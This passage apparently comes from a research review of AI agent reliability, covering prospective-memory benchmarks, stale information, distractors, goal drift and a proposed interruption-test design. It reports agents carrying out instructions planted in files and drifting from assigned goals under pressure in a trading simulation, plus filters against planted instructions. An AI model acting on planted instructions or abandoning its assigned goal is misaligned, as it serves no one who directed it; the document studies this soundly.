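A delay can also occur within a single reply. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave models formatting instructions together with an extra task. Compliance fell most for instructions to end with an exact phrase, by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and fell little for bans on certain words. Some of the failures may reflect ambiguity rather than forgetting. If the user asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds an arithmetic question, a model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and then answer the question. Highlighting the instruction and repeating a reminder at the end raised compliance to between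 90 and 100 per cent, but those prompts also dropped the original writing task, so the reminder may not account for all of the improvement.

### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week for agents. It covers seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue. It may also select actions from a menu that mixes genuine errands with *lures*, actions that nobody asked for.

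The week has 57 event-based and 26 time-based tasks. The agent can't see the time unless it queries the clock, one of 11 hidden channels. The others include email, a bank balance and an appointment portal, and 15 of the tasks depend on what appears in such channels. For example, an agent that has to finish an intake form when it appears in the portal can remember the task and still fail because it never opens the portal.

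Seven tasks carry over from one day to a later one, and 11 updates cancel, reschedule or otherwise change a task. For example, the agent learns that it should pick up a replacement filter when the hardware counter clears, and later that it should wait for a text message instead. If it still goes when the counter clears, it is acting on an outdated intention.

The menu makes the test easier in one respect, because it displays the wording of every open task. At breakfast, for instance, it includes "Take antibiotic at breakfast" alongside "Finish the intake form". The agent therefore doesn't have to recall the errands, only which of the listed actions are due. This is another form of re-prompting, although some menu entries leave out the condition the agent is waiting for.

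The three kinds of delay also increase together in PM-Bench. Simulated hours pass as the agent takes steps and reads text, while a model can finish the whole simulated week in under two minutes of real time. The time-based tasks therefore test whether the agent checks a simulated clock, but not whether it notices real time passing.

### Scoring missed and unnecessary actions

The benchmark's main score, F1, combines three counts. True positives (TP) are actions the agent selects when they are due, false positives (FP) are actions it selects when they aren't, and false negatives (FN) are due actions it fails to select. Then

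F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose three errands are due: sending a budget note, replying about a moved call, and checking in with a manager. An agent that does only the first two has TP = 2, FP = 0 and FN = 1, so it scores 4/5, or 0.8. An agent that sends the note and also does something irrelevant has TP = 1, FP = 1 and FN = 2, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. If the menu has eight entries, an agent that selects them all scores 6/11, or about 0.55. An agent that does nothing scores zero.

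Under this formula, acting late lowers the score more than not acting at all, though most users would not see it that way. If the agent replies about the call one step late, it gets a false negative for the step when the reply was due and a false positive for the step when it sent the reply.

### More monitoring or better timing

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models with eight agent designs. The baseline was a single agent with no special support. A second design had the agent keep a to-do list in its context. Three others used a *heartbeat*, a periodic prompt to consider checking the hidden channels. In one of these, the agent could switch the heartbeat on itself, and in the other two it arrived automatically, every 30 or every 60 simulated minutes. The last three designs used several models. In one, three specialists proposed queries and actions and a coordinator decided. The other two replaced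 the coordinator with a vote.

The counts below are summed over all eight models, which had 648 due actions in total. The number of actions not done on time is calculated from the published F1 scores and false positives.

| Design | Mean F1 (%) | Due actions not done on time | False positives | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0 | 290 | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8 | 290 | 134 | 118 |
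| Optional heartbeat | 65.1 | 250 | 178 | 130 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 270 | 422 | 172 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 254 | 489 | 203 |
| Specialists and coordinator | 45.2 | 374 | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | 37.2 | 339 | 655 | 1,661 |
| Unanimous vote | 35.3 | 419 | 279 | 1,661 |

The to-do list's advantage came entirely from fewer false positives, not from agents doing more errands on time. The 30-minute heartbeat missed only slightly more actions than the optional one, but produced nearly three times as many false positives. A prompt to check for changes seems to make some models take action when they only need to check.

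Making more queries wasn't enough either. The specialists made about 16 times as many queries as the baseline agents, but they and their coordinator completed only 5 per cent of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock. With the optional heartbeat, agents completed 10 per cent of these tasks and 55 per cent of those that required only the clock.

The abstract mistakenly attributes the best score, 65.1 per cent, to "a GPT-5.4 agent". That figure is the average for the optional heartbeat over all eight models, whose individual scores add up to 520.9 (520.9 / 8 = 65.1). GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1 per cent with that design.

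The optional heartbeat's lead also depends on one surprising result. With the heartbeat, Qwen3-8B rose from 42.0 to 71.9 per cent, far above the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which scored 50.0 and 48.5 per cent. Without Qwen3-8B, the average is 64.1 per cent for the heartbeat and 65.0 per cent for the to-do list. Each combination had only one run, on the same simulated week, so neither design is clearly better.

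### Lists kept by a program

In the to-do design, the model writes and updates the list itself. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, hand part of that work to ordinary code. Their Prospective Intention Store (PIS) saves each intention as a record

I = (φ, α, σ),

where φ is the condition to wait for, α is the action, and σ is its status: pending, done or cancelled. For an instruction to email the library at 11:50, φ is the time 11:50, α is the email, and σ starts as pending.

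At each step, the system goes through four stages:

1. The model turns any new instructions into records.
2. It identifies changes to existing records, and code applies them.
3. Code removes records that can't be due, such as those for another time.
4. The model decides which hidden channels to query, then which remaining actions to take, and code marks those actions as done.

With this store, DeepSeek-Chat's F1 rose from 67.7 to 82.9 per cent. It missed none of the seven tasks that carried over between days, whereas it missed four without the store. Six ordinary memory systems, which retrieve notes about the past, scored between 46.5 and 58.3 per cent, all below the plain model. A note about an errand can be relevant long before the errand is due and long after it is done, so its relevance doesn't show when to act.

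Zhao and Wu compare their result with the 65.1 per cent average and claim that small models with the store beat the published large-model agent. DeepSeek leads that average by 17.8 points, but it leads GPT-5.4, which scored 79.1 per cent, by only 3.8. The small Gemma-E2B scored 66.2 per cent with the store, well below the best large models. Qwen3-8B scored 57.2 per cent with the store, less than Liu and Gabriel reported for the same model with just an optional heartbeat.

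The store also closely matches the benchmark. PM-Bench's task records contain a trigger, an action and a status, and its updates cancel, override or reschedule tasks, the same three changes the store allows. Real users may give instructions that don't fit these fields, such as a request to email Dana if the results look worrying. Zhao and Wu tested the store on only one simulated week and didn't measure what each stage contributes.

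In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow for vaguer intentions. Their system, Pro-Memory, stores a goal with references to the messages that support it, and can leave the exact action open until it is time to act. It tracks whether each intention is pending, is ready to carry out, or has led the agent to issue an action. If the user asks the agent to share slides after approval, a discussion of revisions leaves the intention pending, and only the approval makes it ready. Once the agent has shared the slides, Pro-Memory removes the intention so that the agent doesn't share them again.

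Pro-Memory had the highest F1 with four of five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 52.2 to 76.0 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 45.6 to 73.2. Haiku completed 52 tasks on time instead of 39, and its false alarms fell from 46 to 6. With these two models, however, Pro-Memory received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day, which the competing systems didn't. In repeated runs with three models and no feedback, Pro-Memory's average lead over the strongest competitor on PM-Bench was only 1.9 points.

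The scoring of late actions also affects these results, because each one counts as both a miss and a false alarm. With Sonnet, Pro-Memory completed 57 tasks on time and four late, missed 20, and had eight false alarms. Its F1 was therefore 114/(114 + 12 + 24), or 76.0 per cent. If it had never done the four late tasks, it would have scored 114/(114 + 8 + 24), or 78.1 per cent.

The list of pending intentions mattered little. When Bei and colleagues deleted pending intentions at every new event, F1 fell by only about two points with either Claude model, perhaps because the menu still displayed the open tasks. Most of Pro-Memory's advantage over the plain model must therefore come from its other parts, perhaps the extra checks before it acts.

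### What the higher scores measure

When a program keeps the list for the model, the benchmark measures the model and the program together. The program raised DeepSeek's score by 15.2 points, to 82.9 per cent. It also makes models harder to tell apart, narrowing the gap between DeepSeek and Gemma-E2B from 63.5 points to 16.7.

In the extreme case, a program could set a timer for 11:50 and then call the model with an instruction to email the library now. Almost any model would pass, even one that had never seen the original request, so passing would not be evidence of prospective memory. This may well be the best design for the user. Outside a simulation, a time-based intention needs something like this timer anyway, because a model can't act at 11:50 unless a program calls it.

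The model still has to turn the request into a correct record. If the request is for 11:50 and the model writes down 12:50, the timer will go off an hour late. To find where such a system fails, a tester should score the records separately from the actions, and also run the same model with correct records supplied.

### Noticing that time has passed

An agent may also need to judge whether information from earlier in a conversation is still current. A stock price needs a fresh lookup after a few minutes, whereas a published regulation probably doesn't. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations ending with a question the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. Each had three versions, with different time gaps before that question. People judged whether the agent should look again, and the experimenters kept the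 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

The score is the average of two rates, the share of cases needing a lookup in which the model made one and the share of other cases in which it didn't. Without timestamps, no model scored much above 55 per cent, and random guessing gives 50. But this says little about the models. Suppose a conversation needs a new lookup after a day but not after a minute. Without timestamps, the model receives the same text in both versions, so it makes a lookup with the same probability q. Its score on the pair is

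½[q + (1 − q)] = ½,

whatever q is. Even a perfect judge of time would do no better.

The results with timestamps show that models fail to use the time. No model scored above 65 per cent, and most made more lookups whether or not they were needed. Stating the length of the gap directly helped little, so the difficulty wasn't mainly in subtracting one time from another. Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their reasoning less than 4 per cent of the time.

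Models also made more lookups in conversations with more turns, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models use the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is.

A general reminder that time passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on the researchers' examples greatly improved small open models. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

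### Choosing what to recheck

Information can also go out of date within seconds. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a test in which the program changes a file back immediately after the agent has read it. In one condition, the agent's next tool result includes an alert that the file has changed, and in another the agent must view the exact differences before it can answer. An agent that gives the old answer after an alert has failed to use the information, whereas an agent that received no warning may have had no reason to look again.

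An agent that can't recheck everything has to choose what to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six short business memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory was a warning not to repeat a discount that had once lost customers, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. In the main run, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models checked that memory 20 per cent of the time, less than the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 decisions.

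The models had little trouble using the newer record once they saw it. All 32 decisions that followed a model's own lookup of that record agreed with it, as did 145 of 150 decisions when the experimenter used one of the two lookups to supply the record. The experimenter had to know which memory was out of date, so an agent could not use this method by itself.

Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory didn't measurably change which memories the models checked, though the result was inconclusive. A one-sentence rule to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action worked much better, raising the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a similar scenario. The rule suited that scenario because the outdated memory was a limit on the most tempting action, but it wouldn't help an agent whose outdated memory was an old price or test result.

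## Staying on task among distractions

Suppose the agent is waiting for the tests to pass so that it can email Dana. The test log includes a notice recommending an upgrade, and then the user writes that b.py needs the same edit after all. The agent should ignore the notice and act on the user's message. Focus means ignoring distractors while accepting legitimate updates.

| What arrives | The agent acts on it | The agent ignores it |
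|---|---|---|
| A distractor (the upgrade notice) | Failure | Success |
| A legitimate update (the message about b.py) | Success | Failure |

A test made only of distractors covers only the top row, so an agent that ignores everything after its original instructions gets a perfect score. That agent would also fail to edit b.py when the user asked. On a test with equal numbers of distractors and updates, both this agent and one that acts on everything would score 50 per cent.

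### A useful note beside a useless one

*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAB, a benchmark that covers both rows. It adapts the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by removing something the agent needs from each request. The missing information appears instead as a *cue* in a file or command output that agents normally read during the task, next to a distractor, which is a harmless instruction unrelated to the request. The benchmark excludes six tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 could still solve without the cue. In one task, the user wants missing database records recovered. The cue says that the file holding them is damaged or encrypted and gives the number of records, while the distractor is an instruction to save the computer's kernel version to a file.

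The score is a product:

T = U × R

U is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task after the cue has appeared in its context, counting only tasks it can solve when given the full request. R is the share of runs in which it sees the distractor and doesn't carry it out. An agent that ignores everything has an R of 1 but a U near 0, so its score is near 0. The table gives percentages for ten models, all run with the same agent program.

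| Model | Solved with the full request | U | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| GLM-5 | 53 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45 | 63 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 64 | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 57 | 34 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | 61 | 45 | 28 |
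| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

Most agents that followed the distractor still did what the user asked and did the extra errand as well, so a low score here usually means that an agent did too much. In the database task, Opus declined the errand because it hadn't come from the user. But the cue hadn't come from the user either, so that reason alone doesn't distinguish the errand from the cue. Unlike the errand, the cue helps with what the user asked for.

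The agents that carried out the distractor had some reason to do so. It appeared in the project's own files, beside information that turned out to be correct, and a new employee might well have followed it. When Mavali and colleagues removed the cue and left only the distractor, two open-weight models carried it out less often, by 9 to 19 points. Relevance to the task also mattered. MiniMax M2.7 rejected 88 per cent of distractors unrelated to the task, but only 50 per cent of those tailored to it.

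They also tried six filters designed to protect agents from planted instructions. With GPT-5.4 mini, a filter called SIC cut the share of distractors carried out from 65 to 3 per cent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36 to 1 per cent because SIC also removed the cues. On a test made only of distractors, SIC would have looked very successful. Another filter, Task Shield, cut the share of distractors carried out to 7 per cent and still let the agent complete 33 per cent of tasks, but it worked less well with the other two models.

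### Kinds of distractor

Irrelevant text, such as an advert or the kernel errand, is unrelated to the agent's goal. A competing goal gives the agent something plausible to pursue instead, and it can come from the task itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that immediately found the actress it needed, then made three more searches about the same film. In repeated past behaviour, the agent has a long record of similar actions and continues them after the reason for them has gone. A hostile instruction is a security problem because an attacker plants it to turn the agent against its user.

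### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the original goal-drift experiments, which tested the effect of a competing goal in the investment-fund simulation that *Inherited Goal Drift* later reused. The agent was assigned a goal of either profit or low carbon emissions, and news reports and emails pushed it towards the other goal without ever telling it to switch. The messages also included technical questions on unrelated topics. Once the agent had started to buy the wrong stocks, it received news praising the fund's strategy.

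The drift score compares each run with a run that has no such pressure. Let φ be the money invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, divided by all the money available to invest. Then

drift = max(0, φ without pressure − φ with pressure).

If the agent puts 80 per cent of its money into the right stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. The score counts all investments made during the test period, so an agent that drifts and then recovers still has a score above zero. The later version of the score in *Inherited Goal Drift* uses only current holdings and can return to zero, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

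Chance alone can also produce a small positive score, because the formula sets negative differences to zero before the researchers average the 20 runs. If pressure has no effect but φ is 0.1 higher in half the runs and 0.1 lower in the other half, the average drift is 0.05.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's only one and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. The results with the stronger prompt are better evidence about focus, because a fund manager might reasonably give some weight to stakeholders' emails asking for a different strategy unless the instructions rule that out.

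In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. A second score, for inaction, measured how much of the portfolio remained in the old stocks at the end. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens, but it failed to sell some old stocks in the hardest condition. In general, the models drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

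### Length or imitation?

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the original instructions and the decision, but it also gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in one experiment by replacing the whole phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original text, while still applying pressure afterwards. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Haiku's failure to sell, and it rose only slightly with length. So length alone explains little of the drift. But the replacement removed the user's messages and the temporary goal as well as the agent's own actions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the rest.

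In another experiment, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced each of the agent's replies and tool results with a sentence of random characters. Drift scores were higher when the context contained more of these sentences. This shows that the models imitate earlier replies, but it is weak evidence that imitation caused the original drift. An agent that copies random characters can't call the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it hasn't adopted the competing goal. Most of the correlations between this experiment and the original results were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

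They also had models continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when continuing from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than from its own, and Sonnet drifted somewhat when continuing from GPT-4o mini's. The models may have imitated the history they were given, or Sonnet's written reasoning may have contained useful reminders of the goal. Most of these differences weren't significant either.

The newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* resisted the pressure in their own runs but had more difficulty returning to their original goal after a temporary one. After a 32-step temporary phase, they consistently recognised that the goal had changed. Most drifted little over the next ten steps, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more.

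In the same study, a user told the agent outright to minimise emissions, although its standing instructions were to pursue profit. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept pursuing profit in every run, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't. The researchers count abandoning profit as a failure. But many users would consider their own message a legitimate update, so test designers have to decide in advance who may change the goal.

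### How irrelevant words become more likely

Irrelevant text was a known problem before most work on agents. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems that models could otherwise solve, and some of the answers became wrong. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, looked for a mechanism and found one they call *contextual entrainment*, which makes words more likely in a model's output because they have appeared in its context. They measured it as follows:

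1. They gave a model the start of an answer, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".
2. They recorded the model's score for each possible next token. A higher score, or *logit*, means a higher probability.
3. They put an unrelated sentence in front, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
4. They recorded the scores again. The score for "Ottawa" had risen, though it makes no sense as a colour.

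A single random word placed before the question, such as "Promotion", also became more likely in the model's output. Probabilities could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but they typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A word that starts at 1 in 10,000 and becomes 100 times as likely still has a probability of only 1 per cent. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Related sentences sometimes helped. For example, a sentence about the language of Russia made it clearer that a question about Argentina was also about a language.

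Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct word and the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this picked out 36 heads. The table shows the results on questions not used to train the switches.

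| Heads | Distracting word's score: without context; with context | Its average rank: without context; with context |
|---|---|---|
| All on | 8.75; 12.99 | 1,757; 38 |
| 36 off | 7.87; 8.01 | 1,707; 1,290 |

The context raised the distracting word's score by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. Turning them off lowered performance on other tasks, such as spelling and translation, by at most about 3 points. This is good evidence that these heads produce most of the effect for this kind of question.

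However, the correct word had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the distraction changed the probabilities but not the model's first choice. The correct word's lead was smaller for other kinds of question. For the inside colour of fruit, its average lead was only 0.97 with a distracting context, which made it about e^0.97, or 2.6, times as likely as the distracting word.

These results are only indirect evidence about agents. The prompts were a sentence or two long, and the models had to supply one word. An agent's context is far longer and usually mentions the right action as well as the wrong one. A request that names both a.py and b.py should make both names more likely, so entrainment doesn't by itself explain why an agent would edit the wrong file. Many agents also reason before they act, which gives them a chance to reject a word that was likely only because it appeared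 in the context.

Developers also can't just turn these heads off in an agent. Different kinds of question involved different sets of 30 to 110 heads, and the method only works if the distracting word is identified in advance. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that if the sets are separate, a remedy may require a new search for each relation.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) finds that as models grow to 13 billion parameters, entrainment increases for some kinds of context and decreases for others. Copying text is different from being misled by it, so *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) separately measures how much a sentence in the context raises the chance that the model will repeat it and how much it changes the chance of any other answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), the harm to the correct answer levelled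 off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text and was about the same whether that text came before the question, after it or in the middle. If agents behave similarly, a short notice could do as much harm as a long one.

### Pop-ups and notifications

Tests with real interfaces give more direct evidence about agents. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight agents on 116 phone tasks, with and without disturbances. Each task had one fixed disturbance. Some disturbances changed the screen's appearance, and others delayed or dropped the agent's actions. The closest to distractors were unexpected screens, such as adverts, notifications, consent forms and rating requests.

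The agent GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 61.4 per cent of one set of tasks when undisturbed, but only 35.2 per cent when unexpected screens appeared. It also took 2.3 more steps on average with the screens. The smaller 4B version lost only 2.3 percentage points, but its undisturbed score was just 31.8 per cent, so it had less room to fall. The losses for the two UI-TARS agents are harder to interpret because they have no matched control. Their undisturbed scores come from an earlier paper, and the comparison uses one overall score for every kind of disturbance.

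Liu and colleagues found two problems in the failed runs, which a success rate would count together. In *capture*, the agent follows the distractor. Some agents worked through one dialog after another until they ran out of steps, and some treated closing the pop-up as completing the task. In a *failure to return*, the agent closes the pop-up correctly but then resumes at the wrong place, starts over or stops early.

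The researchers think agents failed to return to the task because the pop-up disrupted their memory of it. Part of their evidence is that the same agent had completed these tasks without a pop-up. But the agents received their action history at every step, so the pop-up hadn't erased that history. Some failures may also come from chance differences between two runs, as in InterruptBench.

Their remedy has the model check at every step whether it is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something is in the way and whether it is still on task. These checks reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failures from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. Disturbances still added 15 failures, compared with 16 before, so the checks made the agent better at the tasks in general without making it noticeably more resistant to disturbances.

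Whether an agent closed a pop-up is also an imperfect sign of whether it recognised the distraction. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that using the main screen often makes a pop-up disappear without a click on the close button. OSWorld-Noisy, a desktop test described in *ENVS* (2026), includes distractions that need no response. A simulated second user takes notes or browses folders in other windows while the agent works.

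### Other tasks in between

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted records of unrelated web tasks between two related requests until the context held between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. For instance, a user might ask an agent to save a film and later to buy the film they saved. The researchers also set the browser to the page where the last inserted task had ended.

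Without the inserted tasks, o4-mini succeeded in 46.2 per cent of cases, compared with 21.2 per cent at 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4 to 2.7 per cent. Agents that didn't get back to the right website usually carried on with the most recent inserted task. One was supposed to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico but kept looking for restaurants on Yelp.

The study also records how many agents returned to the right website, so a short calculation can separate capture from later failures. Let c be the success rate without distractors, d the share of distracted runs in which the agent gets away from the distractor, and r the success rate among those runs. If captured runs always fail, the total loss is

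c − dr = c(1 − d) + d(c − r).

The first term on the right is the loss from capture, and the second is the loss from failures after the agent has returned to the right site. Across all context lengths with inserted tasks, o4-mini returned to the right site in 59.1 per cent of runs and completed the task in 21.7 per cent, so r is about 37 per cent. Capture accounts for about 19 points of its 24.5-point loss, and later failures account for 5.6. For GPT-4.1, which returned in only 28 per cent of runs, capture accounts for 32 points of its 37.4-point loss.

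This probably overstates capture, because an agent that went to a third website also counts as captured. The agents that returned may also have had easier tasks. Even so, the main problem seems to have been getting back to the right task, though agents that did still often failed to finish it.

### Neutral filler of the same length

The inserted tasks also made the context much longer, and the browser started on the wrong page. Chung and colleagues didn't test adding neutral text of the same length, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss came from distraction and how much from length.

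Neutral filler is text that has nothing to do with the task and doesn't suggest anything else to do. A test that includes it has three conditions: no added text, neutral filler, and distracting text of the same length in the same place. If their success rates are S₀, Sₙ and S_d, then

S₀ − S_d = (S₀ − Sₙ) + (Sₙ − S_d).

The first term on the right is the drop in success rate due to the extra length, and the second is the drop due to the distracting content. Suppose the a.py agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs with no added text, 74 per cent with 20,000 tokens of unrelated prose, and 50 per cent with 20,000 tokens about editing other files. Length then accounts for 6 points of the 30-point drop, and content for the other 24. In the web test, every condition would also have to start on the same page.

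In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) used this control in a simple retrieval task. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had to find one statement, such as the secret code of the river, in a long context. It was right at least 96 per cent of the time when the rest of the context was up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. When other statements about secret codes replaced this filler, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more.

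However, the loss came mainly from statements that gave a different code for the same river, and the question didn't specify which code was correct. A model that divided its probability equally between two codes would lose ln 2, or about 0.69, in log-probability. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 on average with one rival code in a context of 2,048 tokens, which is worse than an even split, but part of that loss was unavoidable. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that length was harmless here than that the model was easily distracted.

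The kind of filler matters as well. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small models got worse even when the added text was only whitespace. Liu found the same on multiple-choice questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of whitespace, but only to 57.5 per cent with neutral text. Some researchers hide the filler from the model's attention but keep the gap in position numbers. In the retrieval task, this cut accuracy at 32,000 tokens to about half, whereas visible filler did almost no harm. Long runs of whitespace and large gaps in position are unusual inputs, so they may cause problems of their own. The single repeated token in the trading experiment is also unusual, but it caused little drift, which strengthens the case against length as the cause.

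Ordinary prose is a safer choice of filler, but whether it is neutral depends on the task. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses three kinds of filler for arithmetic problems: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, and news and encyclopedia text. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), irrelevant text more than doubled the length of each item, from about 136 to 326 tokens, and left success rates broadly unchanged. None of these tests involved an agent with 150,000 tokens of history, so they don't show that a neutral history of that length would be harmless.

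The same control can test whether an agent's own earlier replies affect it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces each reply with a neutral phrase repeated to the same word count. This matches the length only approximately, because texts with the same number of words can differ in their number of tokens.

The few extra words in a pop-up hardly matter, but closing it uses up a step. The equivalent of neutral filler is a blank screen that also takes one tap to close. If an agent fails as often after the blank screen as after an advert, the advert's content didn't cause the failures.

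## Designing a test that separates the explanations

Controls can help separate the reasons an agent continues smoothly after an interruption, just as a blank screen can separate the effect of an advert's content from the effect of the tap needed to close it. The agent may have kept something from before the stop, reread the transcript or its notes, worked out the rest from the files, or started again. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can save the task at one point and continue from there in several ways.

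### One checkpoint and seven arms

Suppose the agent has removed the function calls from a.py and found that one test was broken before it started. It still has to run the tests, ignore the broken one and email Dana. At this point the program saves a checkpoint of the files, the transcript, any private reasoning, the agent's notes and the model's settings. The experiment has seven arms, which differ in what the agent gets next.

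| Arm | Files | What the next model call receives |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | As the agent left them | The full context, with no stop |
| Live session resumed | As the agent left them | The full context, after a pause in the same process |
| Transcript replayed | A copy | The full context, rebuilt in a new process |
| Notes only | A copy | The request and the agent's notes |
| Environment only | A copy | The request |
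| Wrong notes | A copy | The request and notes from a run on a similar task |
| Fresh restart | Reset to the start | The request |

Every arm includes the user's original request, because an agent without it would have to guess the goal from the files. The request exempts b.py, so every agent can see the exemption. The finding about the broken test appears only in the transcript and the agent's notes.

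A live session can't both continue and pause, so the tester runs each task to the checkpoint twice and randomly chooses which session to pause. Each session also supplies a replayed copy, which gives both live arms a comparison with the same history. Every copy needs its own files and test mailbox, or an email from one arm could appear in another.

Rebuilding the transcript shouldn't repeat any actions. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds it by starting a new process and returning the recorded model replies and tool results instead of calling the model or the tools. The program restores the files from a saved version.

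The program needs to be tested before a model is added. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks without a language model, counting effects in a record outside the framework. LangGraph repeated finished work after a crash but not after a planned interruption, and CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. With either framework, Dana could get two emails through no fault of the model. Khan also had several processes resume the same pending approval at once, and nearly all of them carried out the approved action. Starting several arms of a test in parallel from one checkpoint could cause the same problem.

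A tester can plant a code in the history to check whether the history reached the intended arms. In *The Hidden Footprint* (2026), the experimenters told an agent a random code, ended the process, and asked a new process for the code. The new process could supply it in LangGraph and three other frameworks, but not in CrewAI, which saved only task outputs. In the test proposed here, an agent with the replayed transcript should be able to give the code, and an agent with only the files shouldn't. The tester should ask for the code in a separate copy of the run so that the question doesn't affect the result.

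### What each comparison identifies

| Comparison | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted − live | The effect of the stop | Whether the cause was the resume message or a change outside the model |
| Live − replayed | State outside the replayed text | Where that state is |
| Replayed − notes | The cost of replacing the transcript with notes | Whether the notes left something out or the agent didn't use it |
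| Notes − environment | The benefit of having notes | How much depends on what they say |
| Wrong notes − environment | The effect of plausible but wrong notes | Whether some of their general advice helped |
| Notes − wrong notes | The effect of the notes' content | How much is benefit from the right notes and how much is harm from the wrong ones |
| Environment − restart | The value of the half-finished work | Whether the agent used the work or only avoided damaging it |

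The result for notes depends on who wrote them and how much they had to cover. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes an agent that moved database tables one at a time and then had to leave a note for a reader who couldn't see its conversation. Resuming from the note succeeded in 20 of 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50, and 1 of 20 with 200, so a test with only short histories would have missed the failures. In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the resumed agent had everything right except the number of tables already moved, which the note didn't mention.

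Giving an agent the wrong notes can do slightly less harm than erasing its notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports an experiment that copied runs just after the program had replaced their context, then kept, erased or swapped their memory files. The swapped files were the same length as the originals and came from another task in the same environment. Erasing the files lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and swapping them lowered it by 11.5. Swapping may have done less harm because the swapped notes contained some useful advice about the environment. Notes from another run of the *same* task would contain even more, so a report has to state where the wrong notes came from.

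Giving an agent an irrelevant note tests whether having any note matters. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of which news outlets agents cite, a memory about houseplants had no detectable effect on average across six models. Two of the models shifted, but with so many comparisons this may have been chance.

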